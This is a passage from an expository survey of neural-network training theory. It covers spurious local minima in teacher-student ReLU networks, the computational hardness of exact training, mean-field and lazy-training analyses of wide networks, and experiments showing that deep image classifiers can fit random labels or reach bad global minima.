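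Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of widths up to 20, stopping each run once the gradient for each neuron had norm below 10⁻⁹. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious minimum, meaning a local minimum that is not global.

| Teacher neurons | Student of the same width | Student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
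| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, they found no spurious minima.

A computer never reaches a gradient of exactly zero, so a numerical result alone does not prove that a local minimum exists. Safran and Shamir closed this gap with a Taylor expansion. Suppose that at the final point the gradient has length at most ε, the curvature is at least c in every direction, and the third derivative nearby is at most B. At distance t in any direction, the objective then changes by at least

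−εt + ct²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance t. The objective is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius t than at the sphere's centre, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. They bounded ε, c and B using arithmetic with guaranteed accuracy, and checked that the risk at this minimum is too high for the minimum to be global.

For six neurons, a spurious minimum with a risk of about 0.025 lies within 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the point they found. Five student neurons nearly match five of the teacher's, but each tilts slightly towards the sixth. The remaining student neuron points roughly away from the sixth teacher neuron, and no small change to the weights can correct this without increasing the risk.

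These minima are common, but their risk is fairly low. With 20 teacher neurons, it averages 0.033, compared with 3.4 for always predicting the mean outcome, so a student network stuck at one of these minima still explains about 99% of the variance.

More data would not help, because these are minima of the population risk. If the population risk is higher on the sphere than at its centre by more than twice the uniform deviation, the empirical risk is also higher on the sphere than at the centre, so by the sphere argument it too has a local minimum inside. Safran and Shamir also proved that the minima persist when the inputs have more dimensions, and for nearly all randomly chosen teachers when the input dimension is high.

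Extra neurons help by turning some of these minima into saddle points, from which the risk can fall again. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves this for several infinite families of minima. Two additional neurons are enough for all of these families, and one family needs only one.

### The hardness of exact training

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) shows that minimising the training loss is NP-hard even for a single ReLU, so the difficulty is not specific to gradient descent. The proof encodes the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. The network has one weight for each set, and a clearly negative weight means the set is chosen. A ReLU fits a label of 0 whenever its score is zero or less, so an example labelled 0 can require at least one set containing a given element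 to be chosen. Other examples have a tiny positive label and add a fixed loss for each chosen set, however negative its weight is. Minimising the training loss therefore means choosing as few sets as possible. With two ReLUs, training is NP-hard even if some parameters fit the data perfectly.

An exact algorithm exists for small problems. Once we decide which examples each neuron is active on, the network is linear in its weights on those examples, and fitting a single neuron becomes a convex problem. The algorithm tries every possible division of the examples into active and inactive, and keeps the best result. A line can divide 1,000 points in the plane in about a million ways, which is manageable. In ten dimensions the number is about 5 × 10²³, and each extra neuron multiplies the number of combinations to try.

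*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) credits Arora and co-workers with a polynomial-time algorithm for training networks with one hidden layer, one output and a fixed number of inputs and neurons. The paper extends this algorithm to deeper networks of fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds into only one other neuron. It is an open question whether exact training takes polynomial time for every ReLU network of fixed size.

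*Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) proves that training a two-layer network is NP-hard even with only two inputs and one output, if the width can grow. With two inputs and two outputs, according to *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022), training is as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

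Some lower bounds on training time assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logical puzzles known as 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so the arguments for these bounds no longer hold. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) used the hypothesis to show that no algorithm for a single ReLU can do much better than trying all the divisions, because the exponent of n must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

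The lower bound can be rebuilt on the weaker assumption that finding k mutually connected points in a network of N points takes time N raised to a power proportional to k. The proof of the bound starts from this problem, and Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, notes that the refutation does not contradict the assumption. The refutation also leaves the NP-hardness results unaffected. The new algorithm does not offer a practical shortcut either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

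All these results concern the worst-case dataset. Most also concern finding an exact minimiser, but separating statistical error from optimisation error requires only a near-minimiser. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) also gives lower bounds for near-minimisers, but some of these assume a stronger form of the refuted hypothesis. The results also assume that the algorithm must return a network of the given shape. Brand and colleagues show that any ReLU network of fixed size can be replaced with a larger one that is at least as expressive and can be trained exactly in polynomial time. The larger network may fit the sample better, but it has more parameters to estimate, a drawback that the hardness results do not account for. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) notes that none of the complexity papers on training address overfitting.

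### Checking for a local minimum

A more modest aim is to confirm that training has reached a local minimum. Safran and Shamir could do this because their objective was smooth near the points they found and curved upwards in every direction. At a kink, where a neuron is about to switch on or off for some example, the slope depends on the direction. If many kinks meet at one point, the number of smooth pieces around it can grow exponentially with the number of kinks. It is easy to check that a proposed direction leads downhill, but finding one may require a search through these pieces.

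*Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that testing for a local minimum of a piecewise linear function is co-NP-hard, and extends the result to the training loss of shallow networks with convolution and max-pooling, two operations common in image classifiers. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) shows that the problem remains hard when the test allows some tolerance, even for a network trained on a single example. Ye studied how the difficulty depends on the number of parameters d. For piecewise linear functions written in a standard form, a test can run in polynomial time for any fixed d, with an exponent proportional to d. Under the assumption about connected points, no test can have an exponent that grows more slowly with d.

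Local optimality is easier to test for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks. *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (2018) gives a test that is efficient in most cases. But confirming that a point is a local minimum does not bound ρ, since the global minimum may be much lower.

### The statistical guarantee without the optimiser's

Suppose the courier firm trains a two-layer network with five inputs, ten neurons and d = 60 parameters on a million deliveries. If the weights are bounded, the grid argument for logistic regression still works and gives a uniform deviation of order √((d/n) log n), which is about 0.03, ignoring constants.

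This bound does not require convexity, so it holds at bad local minima as well as good ones. Wherever training stops, the firm knows that the population risk is within about 0.03 of the training loss. It doesn't know how much lower the training loss could have been, so in the bound 2 sup|F − F_n| + ρ, the first term is about 0.06 but ρ is unknown.

The squared loss is never negative, so the training loss F_n(θ̂) is still an upper bound on ρ. If the training loss is 0.001, ρ is at most 0.001. In a problem without noise, the firm can therefore restart training until the loss is almost zero. Even if 94% of runs fail, as they did for Safran and Shamir with 20 neurons in both networks, at least one of 50 independent runs succeeds with probability 95%. But delivery times are noisy, so if training ends with a loss of 1.05, the firm cannot tell whether this is the minimum or whether other parameters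 would achieve 1.00.

### Non-convex problems with a benign shape

Some non-convex problems avoid these difficulties with enough data. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) study problems where the population risk has no bad minima and show when the empirical risk has none either.

The empirical risk F_n can be uniformly close to the population risk F and still have local minima where F is large. Suppose F(θ) = θ² and F_n(θ) = θ² + 0.01 sin(1000θ). The two functions never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 10. As a result, F_n has about 1,600 local minima, and F is close to 25 at some of them.

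Mei and colleagues therefore bound the deviations of the gradients and Hessians too. They assume the parameters lie in a ball, that the gradients and Hessians of single-example losses rarely take extreme values, and that the Hessians change smoothly with θ. If n is at least a constant times d log d, then with high probability both deviations are at most of order √((d log n)/n) throughout the ball.

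Where the population gradient is longer than the difference between the empirical and population gradients, the empirical gradient cannot be zero, so any stationary point of F_n must be near one of F. If the curvature of F at its stationary points is not close to zero in any direction, F_n has curvature of the same sign there. Each stationary point of F then has exactly one counterpart in F_n, and minima correspond to minima and saddles to saddles.

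Their main example is a classifier with a non-convex loss. Let y be 1 for a late delivery and 0 for one on time, and let s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) be the predicted probability of lateness at score u. The loss (y − s(u))² is the square of the probability given to the wrong outcome. Unlike the logistic loss, it never exceeds 1, so a mislabelled example has limited influence. Assume that the model is correct, so the true probability is s(u*) with u* = θ*·x. Moving θ directly away from θ* changes the population risk at the rate

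2E[(s(u) − s(u*)) s′(u) (u − u*)].

Since s is increasing, s(u) − s(u*) has the same sign as u − u*. The rate is therefore positive whenever θ differs from θ*, provided the features vary in every direction. The population risk rises along every straight line from θ*, so it has no other minimum, even though it is not convex.

With enough examples, F_n also has a single local minimum in the ball. Gradient descent with a fixed step size approaches it geometrically, at a rate that does not depend on n or d, and the minimiser is within order √((d log n)/n) of θ*. Mei and colleagues prove similar results for regression with a bounded loss and symmetric noise. They also estimate the centres of two equally likely normal distributions. That problem has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the centres, and a suitable second-order method finds one of them from a random start.

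These guarantees separate the two questions less cleanly than convexity does. A convex objective is convex for any sample, but here the optimiser's success depends on having enough data and, in the classification example, on a correct model. The approach does not work for Safran and Shamir's student network, because the network's population risk already has bad minima.

### Adding neurons to the student

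Bach and Chizat tested how wide a student network needs to be when both its layers are trained. They used SGD on fresh examples from the teacher network, so overfitting a fixed sample could not cause a failure.

In the first experiment, the inputs were two-dimensional and normally distributed, and the teacher network had four ReLU neurons. The student networks had 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons. Each student's neurons started spread around a circle, and training used small steps.

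| Student neurons | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Did not recover the teacher, although four neurons would have been enough |
| 20 | Reached the global optimum |
| 100 | All neurons converged to those of the teacher |
| 1,000 | All neurons converged to those of the teacher |

Matching the teacher's neurons guarantees zero risk, but other solutions might also achieve it. Bach and Chizat describe the success with 20 neurons as an open mathematical question, because their theory covers only the limit of infinite width.

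The second experiment used inputs of dimension 100 and teachers with ten neurons. For each student width, Bach and Chizat made 30 runs with random teachers and random starting weights. Each run took 10,000 steps with a step size of 0.005 and 100 fresh examples per step, for a total of a million examples. A run counted as a success if its final risk was below 10⁻³. Narrow students often failed, and the success rate rose quickly towards 100% as the width increased beyond ten. Bach and Chizat attribute the failures to local minima, but the number of steps was fixed, so some runs may just have needed more.

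Widening the network weakens the statistical guarantee. If the courier firm went from ten neurons to 1,000, the number of parameters would rise from 60 to 6,000, and the estimate of the uniform deviation would rise from 0.03 to 0.3. A useful guarantee for very wide networks therefore has to rely on something other than the number of parameters.

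## A very wide two-layer network, where convexity returns in another space

Widening a network made training more reliable in the teacher–student experiments, but it also made statistical bounds based on the number of parameters useless. Theory for very wide networks therefore describes the neurons by their distribution instead of their individual weights. The training objective is convex in that distribution, which helps explain why gradient descent can find a global minimum. How well the resulting network predicts still depends on how it was trained.

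### Averaging neurons instead of parameters

Divide the output of a two-layer network by its width:

h(x) = (1/m) Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x).

The prediction h(x) is now an average over neurons, so it depends only on the distribution μ of the weights (a, w) across the network. It equals the mean of a·max(0, w·x) under μ, and this still makes sense if μ describes infinitely many neurons.

If half the neurons come from network A and half from network B, the combined network predicts exactly the average of their predictions. Averaging the parameters of linear predictors also averaged their predictions, which made their empirical risk convex. By the same argument, the empirical risk here is convex in μ whenever the loss is convex in the prediction.

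In the model abx with the single example x = y = 1, the parameters (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the example, but their average, (0, 0), does not. A network that contains both neurons and averages their outputs still predicts 1, so its loss is 0. This network is twice as wide, which is why the convex problem has to allow any number of neurons.

### When gradient descent finds a global minimum

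Convexity in μ is not enough by itself, because gradient descent moves neurons instead of mixing distributions. If every neuron in the abx model starts at the origin, none of them moves and the loss stays at 1.

Let J(a, w) be the rate at which the empirical risk changes when we add a small amount of a neuron with weights (a, w). It is the average, over the training examples, of the slope of the loss at the current prediction times the neuron's output. Because the risk is convex in the distribution, any other distribution ν satisfies

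F_n(ν) ≥ F_n(μ) + (mean of J under ν) − (mean of J under μ).

So μ is a global minimum if J is zero at every neuron in the network and at least zero everywhere else, which means no new neuron could lower the risk.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that with infinitely many neurons and infinitely small steps, gradient descent can converge only to a global minimum. The theorem has three main conditions:

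- The initial neurons cover every direction in the space of weights (a, w), as normally distributed weights do.
- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a positive number r multiplies its output by r². A ReLU neuron satisfies this, with one factor of r from a and one from w.
- The distribution of neurons converges to a limit.

The proof also needs the neuron's output to be smooth in its weights, which the kink in the ReLU prevents. Results for ordinary ReLU networks need stronger assumptions.

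Researchers call this infinite-width description the mean-field limit. The term comes from physics, where it describes particles that respond only to the average effect of all the others. Here each neuron moves against the gradient of J, which depends on the other neurons only through the network's predictions.

The proof starts from the scaling condition, which makes J a multiple of r² along any ray from the origin. Once training has converged, the slope of J along each neuron's ray is zero at that neuron. A multiple of r² has zero slope at a positive r only if the multiple is zero, so J is zero at every neuron.

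It remains to show that J is not negative anywhere else. Suppose it were negative in some region of directions. As neurons turn, they deform the sphere of directions continuously, so if they cover every direction at the start, they still do at every finite time, and some always point into the region. Near the end of training these neurons cannot leave, because neurons turn towards lower values of J. They also grow exponentially, because a neuron's length r changes at the rate −2Jr, where J is evaluated at the neuron rescaled to length 1. The distribution would then diverge, contradicting the assumption that it converges.

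A small example shows how width helps. Suppose a network of m neurons of the form a·max(0, bx) is trained on the single example x = y = 1, with each neuron's weights (a, b) starting near the origin in a random direction. A neuron gets stuck if b is negative, or if b is positive but a is below −b, because b then reaches zero before a becomes positive. These cases make up five eighths of all directions. A single neuron in the other three eighths is enough to bring the loss to zero, so training fails with probability (5/8)^m. This is 63% for one neuron, 0.9% for ten and 0.008% for twenty.

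A simpler way to get a convex problem is to fix a fine grid of neurons and train only their output weights. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten values per input weight, it has 100,000 neurons for five inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. In Chizat and Bach's synthetic tests, moving the neurons required only slightly more of them than the smallest possible solution. One test, which had the same mathematical structure, was to recover five spikes from a blurred and noisy signal. Gradient descent failed with six particles but succeeded with ten.

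### How wide and how long

The theorem does not bound the width or the training time. The standard way to estimate the width compares a finite network with the infinite one, but small differences between them can grow exponentially. The resulting bound on the squared gap between their predictions is of order e^(Lt)/m, where m is the width, t is the training time and L is a constant. With L = 1, keeping the bound below 0.01 requires about 2 million neurons at t = 10 and 50 billion at t = 20.

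The theorem also does not cover deeper networks. Bach and Chizat point out that with more hidden layers, the neurons share parameters, so the output is no longer an average of separate neurons.

The condition on J does not give a practical certificate either, because checking that J is nowhere negative requires a search over all possible neurons. Chizat and Bach note that this search is NP-hard for activations such as the ReLU.

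One way to bound the time is to add noise. In *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Chizat (2022) studied gradient descent that adds a normally distributed random move to every neuron at each step. In the mean-field limit, this minimises the risk plus τ times the negative entropy of μ, where τ measures the strength of the noise. The added penalty favours neurons that are spread out. For certain two-layer networks, the gap to the minimum of this penalised objective shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2τρt). The constant ρ comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how much barriers in J can slow the noise as it spreads the neurons out.

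The rate can be extremely slow when the noise is weak, because the available lower bound on ρ is typically of order e^(−α/τ), where α is a constant of the problem. With α and the other constant set to 1, the guaranteed time to reduce the gap a thousandfold is:

| Noise τ | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 760,000 |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Chizat also showed that lowering the noise gradually, in proportion to 1/log t, brings the risk itself to its minimum. But on this schedule, halving the noise requires squaring the training time.

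Recent work also bounds how far a finite network can drift from the infinite one, however long training runs. *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (2026) gives such bounds for SGD, and *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) studies how small the gap can be with noisy training. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, observe that methods relying on noise often only replace an exponentially large width with an exponentially long running time.

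Their own result holds without noise. A neuron in the finite network drifts away from its counterpart in the infinite one where J curves downwards, and the curvature of J is at most proportional to the size of the prediction error. The drift therefore grows by at most a factor of e^(CS), where C is a constant, S is the integral of √E_t over time, and E_t is the infinite network's excess squared error at time t.

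S keeps growing like 2√t if E_t = 1/(1 + t), but never exceeds 2 if E_t = 1/(1 + t)³. The dividing line is a rate of 1/t². Glasgow and Bruna show that if the error falls faster than this after a short initial phase, a finite network can reach any error ε with a number of neurons, training examples and steps that is polynomial in 1/ε and the number of inputs.

This result also covers the statistical question, because the finite network trains on a sample while the infinite one trains on the population. It follows one training path, so it does not need every near-minimiser to predict well. The theorem turns a bound on training time into a bound on width, but it assumes that the infinite network learns fast enough, which nobody has proved in general. In several synthetic problems, Glasgow and Bruna found that the error often fell fast enough when the target was sufficiently smooth.

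### Linearising the network

Another approach makes the network linear in its parameters again. The simplest version fixes the input weights at random values and trains only the output weights. The neurons are then fixed features, so the theory of linear predictors applies.

A network can also be nearly linear when all its weights are trained, provided they barely move. Near the starting parameters θ₀,

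h(x; θ) ≈ h(x; θ₀) + ∇h(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This is linear in θ, with features Φ(x) = ∇h(x; θ₀). The neural tangent kernel maps two inputs x and x′ to the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x′). Researchers call training in this regime "lazy".

How far the weights have to move depends on how we scale the output. Suppose every neuron moves a distance δ in a helpful direction. If the network divides the sum over neurons by the number of neurons, m, the prediction changes by about δ, so changing it by 1 takes a move of about 1, however wide the network is. If the network divides by √m, the prediction changes by about √m × δ, so a move of about 1/√m is enough. For 10,000 neurons this is 0.01, and the linear approximation is accurate over that distance.

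A wide network therefore does not have to train in the linear, or "lazy", regime. Bartlett and colleagues say the mean-field limit corresponds to a smaller and perhaps more realistic initialisation than the one that keeps training in that regime.

Lazy training has a much stronger optimisation guarantee than the mean-field limit. Let K be the n × n matrix of inner products Φ(x_i)·Φ(x_k) between training examples, and c its smallest eigenvalue. Under the squared loss, the gradient of the empirical risk is a sum of the vectors Φ(x_i), weighted by −2/n times the residuals s_i. Its squared length is therefore

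‖∇F_n‖² = (4/n²) Σ s_iK_iks_k ≥ (4c/n²) Σ s_i² = (4c/n)F_n,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of examples. If c stays above zero during training, the gradient cannot vanish until the network fits every example exactly. With a suitable step size, each step removes a fixed fraction of the training loss, just as for logistic regression with a penalty.

Since the minimum training loss is zero, the training loss equals the optimisation error, even when the outcomes are noisy. The courier firm could not measure its small network's optimisation error this way.

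The statistical question is then the same as for linear models with more parameters than examples, where gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest its starting point. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) uses this to describe which function a wide ReLU network learns.

The drawback of lazy training is that the features hardly change. If lateness depends on only two of a hundred inputs, most random neurons respond mainly to the other 98, and lazy training cannot turn those neurons towards the two that matter.

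### Two margins from one network

For classification with the logistic loss, a wide network can separate the training data, so its weights grow without limit and the 2018 convergence theorem does not apply. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, identified the classifier that training approaches and found that it depends on which layers are trained.

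Both possible classifiers have a maximum margin, but they measure the size of a function differently. Write a function as an average over neurons whose input weights v have length 1 and are spread uniformly over all directions:

f(x) = mean over v of α(v) max(0, v·x).

The coefficients α(v) serve as output weights. More than one choice of α may give the same function, so each norm is defined by the choice that makes it smallest.

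| Layers trained | Norm | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Kernel norm | Square root of the mean of α(v)² |
| Both | Variation norm | Mean of \|α(v)\| |

Training the output layer alone is linear logistic regression, so Soudry and colleagues' maximum-margin result applies. As the width grows, the classifier approaches the function with the smallest kernel norm among those that separate the data with a margin of at least 1. If training both layers converges in direction, the resulting function has the smallest variation norm instead.

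The difference comes from how the length of the weights depends on the neurons' contributions. Let C_j = |a_j|‖w_j‖ be the size of neuron j's contribution. If the input weights are fixed at length 1, the squared length of the trained weights is Σ C_j². If both layers train, the squared length is at least 2 Σ C_j, because a_j² + ‖w_j‖² ≥ 2|a_j|‖w_j‖, with equality when |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ for every j. Keeping the weights short therefore limits Σ C_j² in the first case and Σ C_j in the second. Limiting Σ C_j favours solutions with few active neurons, as the lasso favours few nonzero parameters.

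A function made of one neuron shows how much the norms can differ. We can approximate it by spreading the coefficient evenly over all directions within 30 degrees of the neuron's direction. If these directions are a fraction p of the total, α is 1/p on them and 0 elsewhere. The mean of |α| is then 1, but the root mean square is 1/√p. In two dimensions, p is a sixth and 1/√p is 2.4. In fifteen dimensions, p is about 7 in a million and 1/√p is about 370. As the spread narrows to a single neuron, the variation norm stays finite but the kernel norm becomes infinite.

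Chizat and Bach used these norms to bound the error rate on new data. Suppose the inputs have length at most R, and some projection onto k dimensions keeps the two classes at least a distance D apart. For the variation-norm classifier, the main term of the bound is roughly

(R/D)^((k+3)/2)/√n,

ignoring constants that depend on k. For the kernel classifier, k has to be the full number of inputs. With 15 inputs, of which two matter, and R/D = 10, the factor in front of 1/√n is about 300 for the variation norm and a billion for the kernel norm. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the kernel classifier does worse.

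The experiments are consistent with this. Chizat and Bach generated data in which the first two inputs fell into nine small discs on a three-by-three grid. They assigned each disc to one of two classes at random and filled the remaining inputs with noise. They then trained either both layers or only the output layer of a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons. One set of tests varied the sample size with the number of inputs fixed at 15, and another varied the number of inputs with the sample size fixed at 256. In higher dimensions, training both layers gave a lower test error, averaged over 20 runs. With two inputs, training both layers gave a class boundary made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave a smooth one.

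The classifier can also depend on when training stops. In another run, Chizat and Bach trained both layers from very large initial weights, with a small initial step size. Training was lazy at first, and the network approached the maximum-margin classifier for the neural tangent kernel. Later its features changed, and it converged to the variation-norm classifier.

The optimisation question is harder for the variation norm. The kernel classifier solves a convex problem with one coefficient per training example, but no comparable convex method is known for the variation-norm classifier in high dimensions. The theorem for gradient descent does not bound the running time, and it assumes a smooth activation, such as the squared ReLU, although the experiments used the ordinary ReLU.

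### Bounding all three errors together

A complete guarantee for a trained network has to control approximation, statistical and optimisation error at once. In their survey, Jiao and colleagues describe how to do this for parallel networks, which have the form

f(x) = Σ c_kφ_k(x), with Σ |c_k| ≤ M.

Each φ_k is a small network with its own parameters and possibly several layers. The limit M on the outer coefficients controls the statistical error. f matches random signs most closely when all its weight is on the single subnetwork that matches them best. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most M times that of one subnetwork, however many subnetworks there are.

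Training uses projected gradient descent. The outer coefficients start at zero and the inner parameters at random values. After each step, the algorithm projects the inner parameters to within a fixed distance of their starting values and the outer coefficients to within their limit.

The usual optimisation error compares the result with the exact minimiser θ_n. But little is known about θ_n for such a network. Its weights depend on the sample in a complicated way and may be far from anything that training can reach. Jiao and colleagues therefore compare the trained network f̂ with a network f̄ that an approximation theorem constructs explicitly. Adding and subtracting empirical risks gives

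F(f̂) − F° ≤ [F(f̄) − F°] + [F_n(f̂) − F_n(f̄)] + 2 sup|F − F_n|.

The first bracket is the approximation error of f̄. The second replaces the usual optimisation error and is never larger, because no network in the class has a lower empirical risk than the exact minimiser. The analysis of early stopping for logistic regression similarly compared the iterate with θ* instead of θ_n.

The explicit construction makes it possible to bound the second bracket. The proof has three steps:

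1. Start with so many random subnetworks that, with high probability, each subnetwork in f̄ has several close matches among them.
2. Divide each outer coefficient of f̄ equally among its matches. This gives a set of outer coefficients that would already work well with the initial subnetworks.
3. Use convexity to show that gradient descent does about as well as these coefficients. With the inner parameters fixed, the prediction is linear in the outer coefficients, so the objective is convex in them.

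The inner parameters move during training, but dividing a coefficient among R matches reduces the effect of this movement by a factor of √R.

Finding matches by chance requires enormous networks. If each parameter has a 10% chance of landing close enough to its target, a subnetwork with ten parameters matches once in ten billion draws. For regression, the survey presents a theorem by Kohler and co-workers in which the depth of the subnetworks grows with log n. The number of subnetworks must then grow faster than n^(c(log n + 1)) for some constant c. With c = 1 and only 1,000 examples, this expression is about 5 × 10²³.

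For a target function with q inputs and smoothness β, where β roughly counts how many derivatives are well behaved, the theorem bounds the expected excess risk by a constant times

(log n)⁵ n^(−β/(2β+q)).

With five inputs, β = 2 and a million examples, the factor in the bound that is a power of n is about 0.05, compared with 0.002 for the best possible rate. The logarithmic factor is about 500,000, so the bound is useful only for far larger samples. Another result from the same group comes close to the best possible rate using a smooth activation and gradient descent without projection.

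These guarantees do not extend to ordinary dense or convolutional networks trained in the usual way. The projected-descent proof also does not account for any benefit from learning features. It relies on good subnetworks being present at the start and treats any later movement of their parameters as a source of error.

Much smaller parallel networks can work well in practice. Jiao and colleagues trained such networks to solve a one-dimensional differential equation, using gradient descent without projection and ten random starts for each size. As the number of subnetworks rose from 8 to 512, the median relative error fell from 4.3% to 0.11%, and the inner parameters moved less.

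## Deep image classifiers with equal training error and unequal test error

The guarantees for wide networks do not cover the deep networks people use to classify images, but SGD usually brings the training error of these networks to zero on standard image datasets, so optimisation causes little trouble in practice. The statistical question is harder, because two sets of parameters with zero training error can have very different error rates on new images.

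### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Two of them, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The others are multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The researchers then gave every training image a random label and trained the networks again with the same settings.

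| Network | Parameters | Random labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy without regularisers | True labels: test accuracy with regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 89.05% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 81.22% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 53.35% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 50.39% |

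The regularisers were weight decay, which is another name for the ridge penalty, and random cropping of the images for the convolutional networks.

After training on random labels, the networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The networks even fitted images of random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

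ImageNet is much larger, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. When its labels were randomised, a bigger version of Inception fitted 95% of them without any tuning. It still fitted 91% with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

Regularisers therefore do not stop a network from memorising, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels. They aren't essential for good predictions either. On the true ImageNet labels, removing all of them lowered test accuracy from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Restoring only data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, raised it to 73.0%.

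Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + q weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of q numbers each. They project the inputs onto a line so that each lands at a different position, and set one neuron to switch on just before each position. Each neuron is inactive on all inputs to its left, so the output weights can be chosen from left to right, each fitting one more label without changing the earlier predictions. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as any network in the table.

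### Why a bound for the whole class is empty

Let F and F_n now stand for error rates. With random labels, the trained Inception network has F_n = 0 and F = 0.9, so the uniform deviation sup|F − F_n| is at least 0.9. Many statistical bounds on this deviation depend only on the class of networks, the images and n, so they have the same value for the true labels as for random ones, and that value must be at least 0.9. Substituting such a bound for the deviation in 2 sup|F − F_n| + ρ gives more than 1, even when ρ = 0.

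The Rademacher complexity behaves this way because it measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. It was at most 0.01 for logistic regression with bounded weights and a million deliveries, but it is about 1 for a network that can fit any assignment of two labels to the training images. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which also ignores the labels.

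*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against one possible reply, that training reaches only a simple subset of the class. Random labels force a high error rate on new images. If training reached only such a subset, the training error would have to be high as well, but it was almost zero.

The subset could still depend on the labels, and training on true labels might reach only simple networks. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows that two-sided bounds can fail even for such a subset. The random-label experiments also leave open whether SGD can reach a bad solution when the labels are true.

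### Bad minima built from unlabelled images

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that it can. Their method has three steps:

1. Make several copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero, and give each copy a random label.
2. Train a network from an ordinary random start until it fits all these labels.
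3. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their true labels.

The first two steps use no true labels, so the starting point contains no information about the loss that training later minimises. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row.

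| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the bad start raised test error by almost 29 percentage points. Any one of the three ordinary practices removed most of this increase, and with any two together the starting point made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with four architectures on four datasets. The largest increase was about 40 points, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The increase was larger when they used more randomly labelled copies of each image. They used only standard step-size schedules, and note that unusual ones might also have let SGD escape the bad start.

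Plain SGD ended close to its bad starting point, at a distance of 0.21 times the length of the final parameter vector, compared with 0.95 from a random start. With all three practices, the ratio from the bad start was 12.4. By the triangle inequality, the starting vector must have been at least 11 times as long as the final one, so much of this distance comes from shrinking the weights.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, because it changes the path the optimiser takes as well as the solution it reaches. The momentum result fits the claim about the path better than the claim about explicit regularisation. Momentum adds no penalty and leaves the training loss unchanged, but on its own it narrowed the gap to 0.2 points.

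The runs with momentum and with plain SGD minimised the same objective, but their test accuracies ranged from 56% to 89%. We can't separate statistical error from optimisation error here by appealing to small differences in training loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its last layer brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing the predicted classes, as with logistic regression on separable data. So for any tolerance ρ > 0, some near-minimiser of the unpenalised loss has a test error of 44%, and a guarantee that covers every near-minimiser must allow for an error that high. Test error therefore depends on which minimiser training selects, and there are competing explanations of why the usual one is good.

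### Crediting the optimiser

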